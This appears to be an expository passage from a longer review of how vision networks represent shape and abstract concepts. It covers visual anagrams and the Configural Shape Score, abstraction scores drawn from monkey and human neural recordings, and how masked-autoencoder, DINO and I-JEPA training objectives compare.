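An experimenter can test whether a network uses overall shape by keeping the pieces of an image the same and rearranging them so that the correct answer changes. Baker and Elder tried something similar in 2022 by cutting silhouettes across the middle, flipping the lower half and rejoining the halves. Doshi and colleagues point out that flipping a symmetrical shape has no effect, and that plain silhouettes can hide subtle differences in arrangement.

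Doshi and colleagues instead made "visual anagrams", pairs of pictures built from the same 16 square pieces. In one order the pieces form a wolf, and in another they form an elephant. A diffusion model, which makes pictures by starting with random noise and removing a little at each step, generated them. At every step, the model made two estimates of the noise to remove. The first, ε₁, was for the current picture with the instruction to paint a wolf. The second, ε₂, was for the rearranged picture with the instruction to paint an elephant. The program combined them as

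ε = ε₁ + Π⁻¹(ε₂),

where Π⁻¹ puts the pieces of the second estimate back in their original order. Each step therefore made the picture look a little more like a wolf in one arrangement and a little more like an elephant in the other.

The finished set has 72 pairs showing nine kinds of animal. A network f gets credit for a pair only if it names both pictures correctly, so its Configural Shape Score is

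CSS(f) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ⁽¹⁾) = yᵢ⁽¹⁾ and f(xᵢ⁽²⁾) = yᵢ⁽²⁾],

where N is the number of pairs, xᵢ⁽¹⁾ and xᵢ⁽²⁾ are the two pictures in pair i, yᵢ⁽¹⁾ and yᵢ⁽²⁾ are the correct names, and the bracket counts as 1 if both answers are right and 0 otherwise. A network that decides from a patch of fur gives the same answer to both pictures, gets one of them wrong and earns nothing. Random guessing scores 1/81, or about 1.2%. Unlike shape bias, the score can't rise just because a network gets worse at texture.

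The 86 networks' scores ranged from almost zero to close to the human level. The best were all transformers trained with self-supervision (DINOv2) or on images paired with text (SigLIP and EVA-CLIP). The table shows some of the scores next to ImageNet accuracy.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 41.38% | 2.78% |
| BagNet-33 | 61.28% | 5.5% |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 76.35% | 23.61% |
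| DINOv2-B/14 | 84.1% | 61.11% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 74.96% | 77.78% |

The supervised ViT-B/16 and SigLIP are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but the supervised ViT-B/16 solves 17 of the 72 pairs and SigLIP solves 56. So networks with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how well they recognise an arrangement. Shape bias is not a good substitute for the Configural Shape Score either. The two have a correlation of 0.64 across networks, and three training methods that clearly raise shape bias had little or no effect on the score.

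Some of the gap between the two transformers may come from how the study obtained their answers. SigLIP compared each picture with the names of the nine animals, while the supervised network used a classifier for 1,000 ImageNet categories, whose outputs the researchers then grouped into nine. The pictures are also painted in black on grey backgrounds, so they look quite different from ImageNet photographs. A network that found such paintings hard and named half of them correctly, with its success on one picture in a pair unrelated to its success on the other, would score 25%. That is close to the supervised ViT's score, so a low score doesn't necessarily show that a network relies especially on local pieces. A score of 78% is much less ambiguous, because a network can reach it only by regularly giving different answers to the same set of pieces.

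A network might still solve the anagrams using local features at the seams between neighbouring pieces. One way to test this is with BagNets, convolutional networks whose units receive input from an area at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version. They can detect a seam but not a whole animal, and they score close to chance. This makes it unlikely that very local features are enough to solve the anagrams. But each piece is 64 pixels wide, so a network with somewhat larger windows could use how two or three whole pieces fit together, which is more than texture but less than the whole animal.

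### From shared pieces to shared category

Doshi and colleagues also examined which layers of the networks are sensitive to the arrangement of the pieces. They compared activations for three kinds of picture pair, with 60 of each: a wolf and an elephant made of the same pieces, a wolf and an elephant made of different pieces, and two wolves made of different pieces. The activations should be most similar for the same-piece pair if a layer responds to the pieces, and for the two wolves if it responds to the animal.

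In EVA-CLIP, a large image-text model with a score of 77.78%, pictures with shared pieces are the most similar in the early layers. The category begins to have an effect just past the middle of the network. By the last layers, two wolves made of different pieces are the most similar, and shared pieces make almost no difference. In ResNet-50, which scores 16.67%, pictures with shared pieces remain the most similar in every layer, and the category makes only a slight difference at the end.

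For each network, the researchers took the similarity between pictures of different animals made from the same pieces and subtracted the similarity between pictures of different animals made from different pieces. The difference measures how much the shared pieces matter. In the last layer, networks with a higher Configural Shape Score were less influenced by shared pieces (a correlation of −0.70) and more influenced by category (0.80). Some agreement is expected because both measures use the same pictures. But the similarity measure doesn't involve a classifier, so SigLIP's different way of answering can't explain these results. It also shows a step inside the network from local features to something more like an object, which accuracy alone can't reveal. The same relations appeared within the DINOv2 family, whose training uses no category labels.

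In another experiment, Doshi and colleagues tested whether transformers need to combine information from distant parts of the picture by restricting attention in one layer at a time. In one condition, each patch could attend only to patches within one or two steps along the rows and columns of the grid. In the other, it could attend only to patches farther away. The summary token could attend to everything in both conditions.

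In DINOv2-B/14, limiting a middle layer to nearby patches changed the summary token substantially and sharply lowered the Configural Shape Score. Limiting the layer to distant patches made little or no difference to either. The effect of limiting a layer to nearby patches was weaker in early and late layers. The supervised ViT-B/16 depended less on distant patches, as we would expect from a network that makes less use of the arrangement.

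This is an intervention, so it is better evidence of cause than the similarity comparison. It shows that the middle layers of DINOv2 must combine information from beyond the immediate neighbourhood for the network to solve the anagrams. But two steps on this grid cover only 28 pixels, less than half the width of a puzzle piece, so "distant" includes other patches of the same piece. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how much of the animal the network uses at once. It also doesn't show that nearby patches are unimportant, because every other layer could still use them.

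Networks with a high Configural Shape Score also did better on other tests that involve shape. The score had a correlation of 0.76 with how much a network relies on the foreground object instead of the background, compared with 0.32 for shape bias. For accuracy on noisy pictures, the correlations were 0.81 for the Configural Shape Score and 0.62 for shape bias. This suggests that networks that are sensitive to arrangement also tend to separate an object from its surroundings, which a network needs to do before it can represent the object's outline. But the networks also differ in size and training data, and either could improve all of these scores.

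### Outlines without detail

In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a study of more than 200 networks in the journal *iScience*. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became solid black silhouettes, while others showed only a texture, such as fur, with no recognisable outline. A third kind filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which kept its internal detail but destroyed the usual outline. No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all the conditions, and the networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone.

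This finding strengthens the earlier silhouette result from Baker and colleagues, since a black silhouette has no misleading texture. It also covers networks with many designs and training methods. But a network that recognises silhouettes less well than people do may still use the outline. Silhouettes are also rare in most photograph collections, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the gap.

The study measures a different ability from the anagram test, so it need not contradict Doshi and colleagues' finding that the best networks approach human performance on anagrams. An anagram keeps the eyes, ears and shading and requires the viewer to use their arrangement, whereas a silhouette leaves only the outer edge. A network could recognise an elephant from the positions of its eye, ear and trunk but fail to recognise its silhouette. Good results on anagrams are therefore evidence that some networks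 represent how an object's parts are arranged, but not that they recognise a shape however it is drawn.

Broken outlines are even harder for networks to recognise. If small gaps interrupt the line drawing of a pan, people join the fragments and still see a pan. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) reports that most of more than 1,000 networks failed catastrophically at naming objects with fragmented contours. Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, describe a test of this kind with 50 people and 1,038 networks, using objects from 12 categories such as bananas and shovels. Tartaglini and Lepori found attention heads that follow continuous outlines, but such heads evidently don't guarantee that a network can join the pieces of a broken one, though Tartaglini and Lepori tested grouping rather than naming.

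"Shape" can also mean the solid form of an object, which stays the same when its outline changes with the viewing angle. *ShapeY* (Nam, Rios and Mel, 2026) tests how well networks recognise this form, using 68,200 greyscale pictures of 200 three-dimensional objects from many viewpoints. It uses nearest-neighbour matching to check whether views of one object lie close together in the network's representation, so it needs no category names. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) reports that networks trained on sequences of views, together with information about the camera's movement, match human accuracy in experiments on three-dimensional perception. This is compatible with the failures on silhouettes, because a solid object seen from several sides provides shading and depth that a silhouette lacks.

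Naming a familiar object from its outline is a different task from comparing two outlines. The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) describes tests of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. According to Katherine Storrs, the study's senior author, these systems were excellent at recognising objects but bad at comparing line lengths or unfamiliar shapes. An unfamiliar shape has no learned name, so a system can't rely on an association between an outline and a category.

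### Is the architecture to blame?

In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Kayyam (2026) argues that purely feed-forward convolutional networks, in which information moves only from input to output, are fundamentally biased towards texture. Kayyam attributes this bias to their architecture, and so argues that more data or altered training images won't fix it. Kayyam calls for architectures that can integrate information across the whole picture and reason about how its parts are related.

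The disagreement with Burgert and colleagues is partly about terminology. Kayyam contrasts global shape with local texture, whereas Burgert and colleagues treat local shape as a separate category. The contour of an ear is local detail under the first scheme and shape under the second. Convolutional networks can therefore lack a texture bias and still make little use of an object's overall shape. The results for the standard ResNet-50 fit this description. It depends heavily on local shape, performs fairly well when the global arrangement is gone, and scores poorly on anagrams.

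Researchers disagree about the causes, and the evidence for a purely architectural explanation is weaker. Newer training more than doubled ResNet-50's relative accuracy without local shape, so its design doesn't fix which cues it relies on. This doesn't refute Kayyam, since coping with shuffled pieces is not the same as integrating a whole shape. A study described in the Kempner Institute's *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step* is more relevant. It found that feed-forward networks can join small oriented fragments into an outline, so they don't need feedback connections to do this. The study leaves open whether they learn to do it from ordinary photographs. Doshi and colleagues note that such work typically uses artificial images or additional training because it aims to find out what an architecture can do.

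A BagNet's architecture prevents it from combining distant parts of an object, however it is trained. A transformer can combine them, but it doesn't necessarily learn to. The supervised ViT-B/16 and SigLIP's ViT-B/16 have the same basic design, but their Configural Shape Scores differ by 54 percentage points.

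## When does a learned concept carry over to new contexts?

A linear probe trained on two settings can be perfectly accurate even when the concept doesn't carry over from one to the other, as in the example of mugs and bowls on desks and in sinks. The measures that detect carry-over come from an experiment on monkeys.

### A hidden context in the monkey brain

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, taught two monkeys to respond to four fractal images by either releasing a button or holding it down. The correct response to every image switched without warning every 50 to 70 trials, so the task had two contexts. On the trials the researchers analysed, nothing on the screen showed which context applied. After a switch, the monkeys got the first image wrong but then did better than chance on images they hadn't yet seen in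 the new context. This suggests they inferred the switch instead of relearning each image separately.

The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas. Four images in two contexts made eight conditions. To measure cross-condition generalisation, they trained a linear classifier to tell the contexts apart using three of the four conditions in each context, tested it on the remaining two, and averaged the accuracy over every choice of training conditions. Ordinary decoding also tests a classifier on new trials, but from conditions in its training set.

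The two measures can differ widely. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, just after an image appeared, ordinary decoding identified the context with about 90% accuracy, while cross-condition generalisation was at chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex, just before the image appeared, ordinary decoding was also about 90% accurate, and cross-condition generalisation was about 80%.

High decoding accuracy is a weak result because, with enough neurons, a linear classifier can separate almost any grouping of conditions, even if each condition's activity pattern is random. Bernardi and colleagues showed this in a small artificial network trained on handwritten digits from 1 to 8 to report whether each digit was odd or even and whether it was greater than 4. There are 35 ways to split eight digits into two groups of four. A linear classifier reading the last hidden layer was nearly perfect on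 all 35, but only the two groupings the network had learned to report, odd versus even and small versus large, carried over to digits left out of the classifier's training.

### The abstraction score

The abstraction score needs no classifier, only the average activations for each class of image. Suppose the concept is shape (square or circle) and the contexts are two colours. *How are linear representations learned?* defines the score as

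α = (u_red · u_blue) / (‖u_red‖ ‖u_blue‖),

where u_red is the mean for red squares minus the mean for red circles, and u_blue is the same difference for blue ones. This is the cosine of the angle between the two steps. It is 1 if they are parallel, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Bernardi and colleagues introduced this measure as the parallelism score. They split eight conditions into two groups of four and paired each condition in one group with one in the other. This gave four directions, and they averaged the cosines of the six angles between them. To avoid assuming which conditions correspond, they tried all 24 possible pairings and kept the highest average. Keeping the highest average raises the score even for random data, so they compared the score with scores from shuffled data.

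A code with three activations shows how the score can fall while decoding stays perfect:

| Class | Mean activations |
|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 1, e) |
| Red circle | (−1, 1, −e) |
| Blue square | (1, −1, −e) |
| Blue circle | (−1, −1, e) |

The first number tracks shape and the second tracks colour. The third depends on the combination of the two. The step from circle to square is (2, 0, 2e) for red and (2, 0, −2e) for blue, so

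α = (4 − 4e²) / (4 + 4e²) = (1 − e²) / (1 + e²).

The score is 1 when e = 0, 0.6 when e = 0.5 and 0 when e = 1.

At e = 1, the first number still separates squares from circles in both colours, so a probe trained on all four classes can be perfect. A classifier trained only on the red pair uses the direction (2, 0, 2), which is equivalent to adding the first and third numbers. The sum is 2 for the red square and −2 for the red circle, but 0 for both blue shapes, so the classifier is at chance on blue. Training on red images alone cannot prevent this, because among them the third number tracks shape exactly as well as the first.

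### From the score to an error rate

The score also predicts how often a classifier will fail in the new context. *How are linear representations learned?* derives the approximation

P(error) ≈ Φ(−‖u‖α / 2σ),

where ‖u‖ is the distance between the two blue means, σ is the spread of blue images of one shape along the classifier's direction, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

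The classifier built on red images measures how far each image lies along the red direction. The blue means are ‖u‖ apart, but only ‖u‖α apart along the red direction, because projecting a vector onto another direction multiplies its length by the cosine of the angle between them, which here is α. If the classifier's threshold is halfway between the blue means, each mean is ‖u‖α/2 away from it, and an image is misclassified when noise moves it further than that toward the threshold.

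If ‖u‖/2σ = 2, the error is 2.3% at α = 1, 15.9% at α = 0.5 and 50% at α = 0. Halving α from a perfect score of 1 to 0.5 therefore makes errors about seven times as common. At α = −0.5 the error is 84.1%, worse than guessing, because the classifier tends to mistake each shape for the other.

The formula assumes that the classifier's outputs follow a bell curve, and that its threshold has been moved to the midpoint between the two blue means. The second assumption can hide errors. Suppose a network represents red circles as −1, red squares as 1, blue circles as 2 and blue squares as 4. The abstraction score is 1, but a classifier that keeps its original threshold of 0 calls every blue image a square. Chung and Abbott describe an efficient solution to tasks like the monkeys' as one in which a change of context only requires shifting or rotating the dividing surface, but finding the right shift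 takes some information about the new context. Cross-condition generalisation keeps the original threshold, so it detects the failure that the abstraction score misses.

Bernardi and colleagues describe two other reasons why transfer can be poor despite a high score. The two classes may lie much closer together in the new context, which makes ‖u‖ small. Or the noise in the training conditions may have an uneven shape that tilts the classifier away from the line between the means.

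### Carry-over against flexibility

Perfect abstraction limits how a flat boundary can group the classes. When e = 0, the four means in the example form a flat square. A flat boundary can separate squares from circles or red from blue, but it can't separate red squares and blue circles from red circles and blue squares. Some tasks require this kind of grouping. In the monkey experiment, for instance, whether to release the button depended on the combination of image and context.

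The third number makes the mixed grouping readable, at the expense of carry-over. With noise of σ = 0.5 in every direction, the example gives these error rates:

| e | Abstraction score | Error of a red-trained shape classifier on blue | Error on the mixed grouping, read from the third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 9.0% | 15.9% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 2.3% |

The trade-off is not strict, because a code can support both uses well when there is less noise. Halving the noise reduces the errors at e = 0.5 to 0.4% and 2.3%. In simulations, Bernardi and colleagues also found a wide range of distorted squares that combine good carry-over with the ability to support any grouping.

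They measure that flexibility by shattering dimensionality, the average accuracy of a linear classifier over all the ways of splitting the conditions into two equal groups. A random code has the highest flexibility and no carry-over. In a code that only clusters conditions by context, context carries over very well, but almost nothing else can be read from the code. The monkeys' neurons fell between these extremes. Before an image appeared, shattering dimensionality was 0.70 to 0.75 in the three brain areas. This was clearly higher than in simulated codes that had the same cross-condition generalisation but kept context, reward and action perfectly separate. Context, and whether the previous trial had brought a reward, still carried over in all three areas.

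After the image appeared, shattering dimensionality rose to about 0.88, and the representation of context in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex stopped carrying over to new conditions. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that the neurons were combining image and context non-linearly to choose a response, which would explain both changes. They recorded too few neurons to test this in the brief interval when the decision probably took place.

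People's brains seem to make a similar compromise. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position and gaze*, recorded 726 neurons while 21 people used a joystick to chase prey around a screen. The ten main directions in the neurons' map of the player's own position captured 70.7% of the variation in that map, but only 12.4% of the variation in the map of the prey's position. The two maps were largely separate, which should help prevent confusion between them. Even so, the researchers report that linear decoders trained on one character's position transferred to another's.

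In artificial networks, the non-linear function in each layer may make learned concepts carry over less well to new contexts. *How are linear representations learned?* proves, for infinitely wide layers and simplified data, that two standard families of non-linear function never raise a positive abstraction score and generally lower it. However, Odonnat and colleagues found that ordinary probes on vision transformers most often worked best right after the non-linear function in the MLP block. Both results could hold if the function lets probes read out more groupings but bends directions that would otherwise stay parallel. Testing this would require measuring both ordinary probe accuracy and accuracy in new contexts, before and after the same function.

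### Concepts as directions in language models

According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode high-level concepts as approximately straight directions in their activation space. A classic example is early word vectors, the lists of numbers that a simple language model learns for each word. Subtracting the vector for "queen" from that for "king" gives nearly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", so the concept of gender has nearly the same direction in two contexts, royalty and ordinary people.

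*How are linear representations learned?* credits Park, Choe and Veitch with a formal version of the hypothesis. In their version, a binary concept is linear if changing only that concept always moves the activations in the same direction, though the distance can vary. For two contexts, this is equivalent to an abstraction score of exactly 1. A score of −1 doesn't qualify because the two changes lie along the same line but point in opposite directions, so adding the "king minus queen" direction would make a man's vector more like a woman's. The score also measures how close a concept comes to meeting this yes-or-no definition.

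The degree of carryover matters in practice. Researchers use linear probes to detect concepts in a language model's activations, and they add concept directions to the activations to steer its output. Both methods require a direction found with one set of prompts to work on others. If the score is only 0.5, a probe can look very accurate in its original setting and make several times as many errors elsewhere.

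Real networks seldom reach a perfect score of 1. In a convolutional network trained on pictures of simple coloured objects, the score for shape levelled off well below 1. In DINOv3, the score for shape on similar pictures tended to rise with depth.

The same paper tested whether removing a non-linear function would help. In the MLP block just before the measured activations, the researchers replaced the function with one that returns its input unchanged. In DINOv3, the score rose or stayed the same in every layer. They also tried this on Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model, with 18 concepts that each represent a change of language. For English to Spanish, for example, the direction from "man" to "hombre" should match the direction for other word pairs. The score rose for all 18 concepts, and a probe's accuracy on held-out contexts rose or stayed the same for 17 of them, though the average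 gain in accuracy was only about one percentage point. Removing the function also changes the activations in other ways, so the higher score may not fully explain the gain.

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) later applied both neuroscience measures to language models performing a text version of the monkeys' task.

### New combinations of familiar rules

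Carry-over should be most useful when familiar elements appear in new combinations. *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (Ito, Klinger and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a task made of 12 rules. Four sensory rules specify what to attend to, such as the colour red, four logic rules specify what to check, such as whether two stimuli both have that property, and four motor rules specify which finger to use. Each context combines one rule of each type, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 contexts.

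People practised four contexts that together included all 12 rules. They then scored 87.7% on the practised contexts and 84.2% on new ones, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy was slightly higher on new contexts that shared two rules with a practised context (84.9%) than on those that shared one (83.5%).

Ito and colleagues also calculated abstraction scores from brain scans taken during the task. For each pair of rules, such as "both" and "either", they compared the 16 directions obtained by holding the other two rules fixed. In brain regions where the score was statistically significant, it averaged 0.15 for sensory rules, 0.22 for logic rules and 0.29 for motor rules. These averages are hard to compare with the ideal of 1 because noise in the scans pulls every cosine towards zero, while averaging only over significant regions makes the result higher than it would be for the whole brain.

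The researchers then trained small networks with two hidden layers of 128 units. Some first learned single rules, some pairs of rules, and some both. None had trained on the full three-rule task before their first test on it.

| Pretraining | Accuracy on the full task | Abstraction score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | lowest |
| Single rules | 32% | higher than with none |
| Pairs of rules | 71% | higher than with single rules |
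| Both | 92% | no significant rise over pairs |

During the combined pretraining, the score and the accuracy on the full task rose together, with a correlation of 0.88. Ito and colleagues conclude that abstract representations directly helped the networks generalise, but the evidence doesn't establish this, because almost anything that improves during pretraining would correlate with accuracy. Moving from pretraining on pairs of rules to both kinds of pretraining also raised accuracy by 21 points without significantly changing the score, so the network must have improved in some other way, perhaps by learning the individual rules better.

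A network can also generalize to new contexts without pretraining. One such network reached 96% on four unseen contexts after training on the other 60, but it needed up to 4.2 times as many examples as the pretrained network to perform comparably. After training on only four full contexts, as people had, the network without pretraining scored 94% on those four and 29% on new ones. The network that had first learned pairs of rules scored 87% on new contexts, close to the human result.

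In a version of the network with three hidden layers, the score peaked in the first layer for sensory rules, in the second for logic rules and in the last two for motor rules. The brain scans showed a similar order, from sensory areas through association areas to motor areas. Object categories may follow a different pattern. *How are linear representations learned?* reanalysed recordings from macaques and found higher scores in the inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area, than in the earlier area V4, both for whether an object is natural and for whether it has limbs. A concept seems to be most abstract at the stage of processing where it is needed.

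### The choice of concepts and contexts

An experimenter has to choose a concept and a set of contexts before calculating either measure. Bernardi and colleagues depended less on the choice of concept because they tested all 35 ways of splitting their eight conditions into two equal groups. With 16 conditions there would be 6,435 ways, and with ordinary photographs there is no complete list of conditions. A network could therefore have a perfectly abstract code for a category that nobody thought to test. A score also applies only to the contexts used to calculate it, since the direction from bowl to mug might be the same on desks and in sinks but different in line drawings.

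The held-out conditions are also new only to the classifier. The monkeys had seen every image in both contexts many times, and a vision model has usually been trained on pictures of mugs in sinks. Bernardi and colleagues assume that generalising to such conditions is a good proxy for generalising to truly new ones, but accept that the proxy may fail when the new situation is very different from familiar ones.

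A high abstraction score doesn't show that a property is high-level. Adding 0.1 to every pixel of a photograph moves it in the same direction in pixel space, whatever the photograph shows, so brightness has an abstraction score of 1 before the network processes the image. The score is evidence of a concept such as "mug" only if the mugs in different contexts don't share a simple cue, such as colour, that separates them from bowls.

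A low score can also be misleading. It rules out a shared direction for a concept, but the network may still encode the concept non-linearly in a form that later layers can use. Suppose a network represents red squares as (1, 1), red circles as (−1, 1), blue squares as (−1, −1) and blue circles as (1, −1). The step from circle to square is (2, 0) in red and (−2, 0) in blue, so the score is −1. But multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for every square and −1 for every circle, so a later layer that can compute products can identify shape. Li and colleagues' probes for whether two patches belong to the same object relied on products in this way.

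It is also difficult to show that behaviour depends on the format of a code. Bernardi and colleagues point out that a monkey could solve their task with a large look-up table of trial sequences and no abstract code for context. Their evidence that the format matters comes from trials on which the monkeys made mistakes. On these trials, cross-condition generalisation for context was 7 to 11 percentage points lower, a significant drop in all three brain areas, while ordinary decoding accuracy did not drop significantly. But ordinary decoding fell by 5 to 7 points, almost as much as cross-condition generalisation did in the two prefrontal areas, and its estimates were much noisier. The monkeys may have made mistakes because their neurons held less information about the context, whatever its format.

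## Which training objectives, data and tasks produce abstraction?

The supervised ViT-B/16 and SigLIP differ in both training objective and data, so comparing them can't show whether the objective or the data explains their very different scores on visual anagrams. Experiments that change one aspect of training and measure the resulting representations give better evidence.

### Predicting pixels, outputs or representations

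He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, introduced the masked autoencoder. It cuts a photograph into 196 patches and removes 147 of them at random. An encoder, the part that researchers keep after training, processes only the remaining 49. A smaller network, the decoder, receives the encoder's output along with a placeholder for each missing patch, marked with its position, and predicts the missing pixels. Training minimises

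L = (1/|H|) Σ_{i∈H} ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖²,

where H is the set of hidden patches, xᵢ is a patch's true pixel values and x̂ᵢ is the prediction. If only a few patches are missing, the network can fill them in by extending nearby lines and textures. Hiding most of the image makes that harder. Linear probes on ImageNet reached 73.5% when He and colleagues hid three quarters of the patches, and as little as 54.6% when they hid fewer.

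Self-distillation, as in DINO, predicts no pixels. The program takes several crops of one image, some large and some small. The teacher receives only the large crops and the student receives all of them. Each network converts its crop into a long list of scores and then into proportions that sum to one. For each pair of different crops, training minimises

L = −Σₖ tₖ log sₖ,

where tₖ and sₖ are the teacher's and the student's proportions. If the student has only the handle of a mug and the teacher has the whole mug, the student must still produce the teacher's output, so it has to rely on whatever the two crops have in common. Only the student learns from the error. Both networks could match perfectly by giving the same output for every image, a failure called collapse. DINO avoids this by subtracting a running average from the teacher's scores, which stops one output from dominating, and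 by sharpening the proportions, which stops them from becoming uniform.

Joint-embedding prediction (JEPA) hides part of the image, as a masked autoencoder does, but predicts a representation of the hidden part instead of its pixels. Assran, Duval and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture*, built a version for images called I-JEPA. Each training step works as follows:

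1. A target encoder processes the whole image and produces a list of numbers for every patch. The program picks four blocks of patches, each covering 15–20% of the image, and their lists become the targets.
2. A context encoder processes a large block of the same image, minus every patch that belongs to a target.
3. A predictor takes the context encoder's output and the positions of the patches in one target block, and predicts their lists. It repeats this for each block.
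4. Training adjusts the context encoder and the predictor to reduce (1/M) Σᵢ Σ_{j∈Bᵢ} ‖ŝⱼ − sⱼ‖², where M is the number of blocks, Bᵢ is the set of patches in block i, sⱼ is the target for patch j and ŝⱼ is the prediction. The target encoder's weights follow as a running average of the context encoder's.

JEPA can also collapse, since a target encoder that always gives the same output would be trivial to predict. *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) attributes JEPA's stability largely to the asymmetry in the last step, where the error never directly adjusts the target encoder.

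If a hidden block contains wood grain, a masked autoencoder is penalized for every streak it gets wrong, even though the rest of the image doesn't show where the streaks are. I-JEPA instead predicts the output of a target encoder, which can omit the streaks and represent only "wooden desk". *Next-Embedding Prediction Makes Strong Vision Learners* (2025) also trains a model to predict representations, without a decoder.

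### Does pixel error reward the wrong detail?

Assran and colleagues tested the effect of the prediction target by training I-JEPA to predict representations, as it usually does, and again to predict pixels. They then trained linear probes using 1% of ImageNet's labels, about 13 images per category. Accuracy was 66.9% with representations as targets and 40.7% with pixels, even though the pixel version made 800 passes through the training data and the other made 500.

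The benefit of predicting representations depended on which parts of the image were hidden. A smaller I-JEPA model reached 54.2% accuracy when it predicted four large blocks, but 17.6% when scattered patches were hidden. Masked autoencoders did better with scattered patches than with large blocks. The choice of what to hide can therefore matter as much as the choice of what to predict, and the best way to hide parts of the image depends on what the model predicts.

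The 26-point gap also exaggerates how far behind masked autoencoders are. When Assran and colleagues used whichever method suited each model best, a linear probe or further training of the network, a masked autoencoder reached 67.1% with the same few labels and an I-JEPA model of the same size reached 69.4%. Linear probes on three larger or finer-grained models show what each objective favours:

| Model | ImageNet categories | Counting objects | Judging distance |
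|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder (ViT-H/14) | 77.2% | 90.5% | 72.4% |
| I-JEPA (ViT-H/14) | 79.3% | 86.7% | 72.4% |
| DINO (ViT-B/8) | 80.1% | 86.6% | 53.4% |

DINO is the best at categories and by far the worst at distance, probably because matching different crops teaches it to ignore where things are and how large they look. I-JEPA loses much less distance information. The DINO model is smaller and uses finer patches, so the objective may not explain all of the difference.

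Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, give a mathematical reason why training on pixel error can miss the features needed for perception. Suppose photographs of mugs vary only in the brightness of the desk, with a variance of 100, and the shape of the handle, with a variance of 1. A network that can store one number has an average squared error of 1 if it stores the brightness and 100 if it stores the handle. Minimising pixel error therefore means storing the brightness, even if the handle distinguishes a mug from a bowl. This is exact for a linear autoencoder, because the best code with K numbers keeps the K directions in pixel space with the most variance.

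To test whether those directions help recognition, Balestriero and LeCun trained classifiers on filtered images from TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Accuracy was 45% on images that kept only the top directions, with 90% of the variance, and 55% on images that kept only the bottom directions, with 20% of the variance. The comparison is a little lopsided because variance in photographs is concentrated in relatively few directions, so the bottom set contains far more of them. Still, it shows that a network can reconstruct most of an image's variance while missing much of what identifies its contents.

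Two further results fit this explanation. Autoencoders learned the top directions much faster than the bottom ones, which may be why masked autoencoders keep improving after very long training. Autoencoders with the same reconstruction error also differed widely in how accurate a classifier was on their codes, from 50% to almost 90% on ten ImageNet categories. The better ones had also been trained with category labels, so good reconstruction is compatible with useful features but doesn't guarantee them. Balestriero and LeCun also prove, for linear networks, that hiding patches can shift the code towards useful directions, while adding Gaussian noise to the pixels can't. By this account, masked autoencoders learn useful features because of the masking, even though they are trained on pixel error.

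The argument depends on what the pictures show. For images without backgrounds, such as digits, Balestriero and LeCun found that the high-variance directions were also useful for recognition. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza (2026), in *Handwritten Text Recognition Lives in the High-Pixel Variance Subspace*, predicted the same for handwriting, because most of the variance in a line of handwriting comes from the ink, which is what a reader needs. They trained the same encoder with six objectives on six collections of handwriting in five languages, froze it, and trained a small network to read out the letters. This task needs a representation that keeps local detail, such as the difference between "e" and "c". The masked autoencoder got 5.5% of characters wrong on average, compared with 14.7% for I-JEPA and 19.2% for a method that matches altered copies of an image.

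### The reply from fine-tuning

Kaiming He and colleagues accept that masked autoencoders do relatively badly with linear probes, but question whether linear probes are the right test. They froze most of a 24-block encoder and trained only the last few blocks on ImageNet's labels.

| Part of the encoder trained on labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (linear probe) | 73.5% |
| Half of the last block | 79.1% |
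| The last block | 81.0% |
| All 24 blocks | 84.9% |

MoCo v3, which learns by matching crops of the same image, classified images more accurately than the masked autoencoder with a linear probe, but less accurately once a single block of each network was fine-tuned. The masked autoencoder apparently contains category information that a linear classifier can't use until that block is tuned.

The result from fine-tuning a single block is stronger evidence for this than the result from fine-tuning all 24. Full fine-tuning uses the labels to change the whole network, and the same architecture reached 82.5% from labels alone, so pretraining accounts for only the last 2.4 points. Fine-tuning one block leaves the other 23 as they were after pixel prediction. But a representation that needs another trained block to decode it is less abstract in the carry-over sense, where a simple classifier should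 work in new contexts without more training.

Part of the weakness may come from which layers researchers test. The last layers before the output have to prepare pixels, and a deeper decoder can take over that work. When He and colleagues increased the decoder from one block to eight, linear-probe accuracy rose from 65.5% to 73.5%, while fine-tuned accuracy barely changed. Yang, Li and colleagues found in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025) that the most useful features in a 32-block masked autoencoder were already present by about block 20. They suspect that the remaining blocks act as an extension of the decoder.

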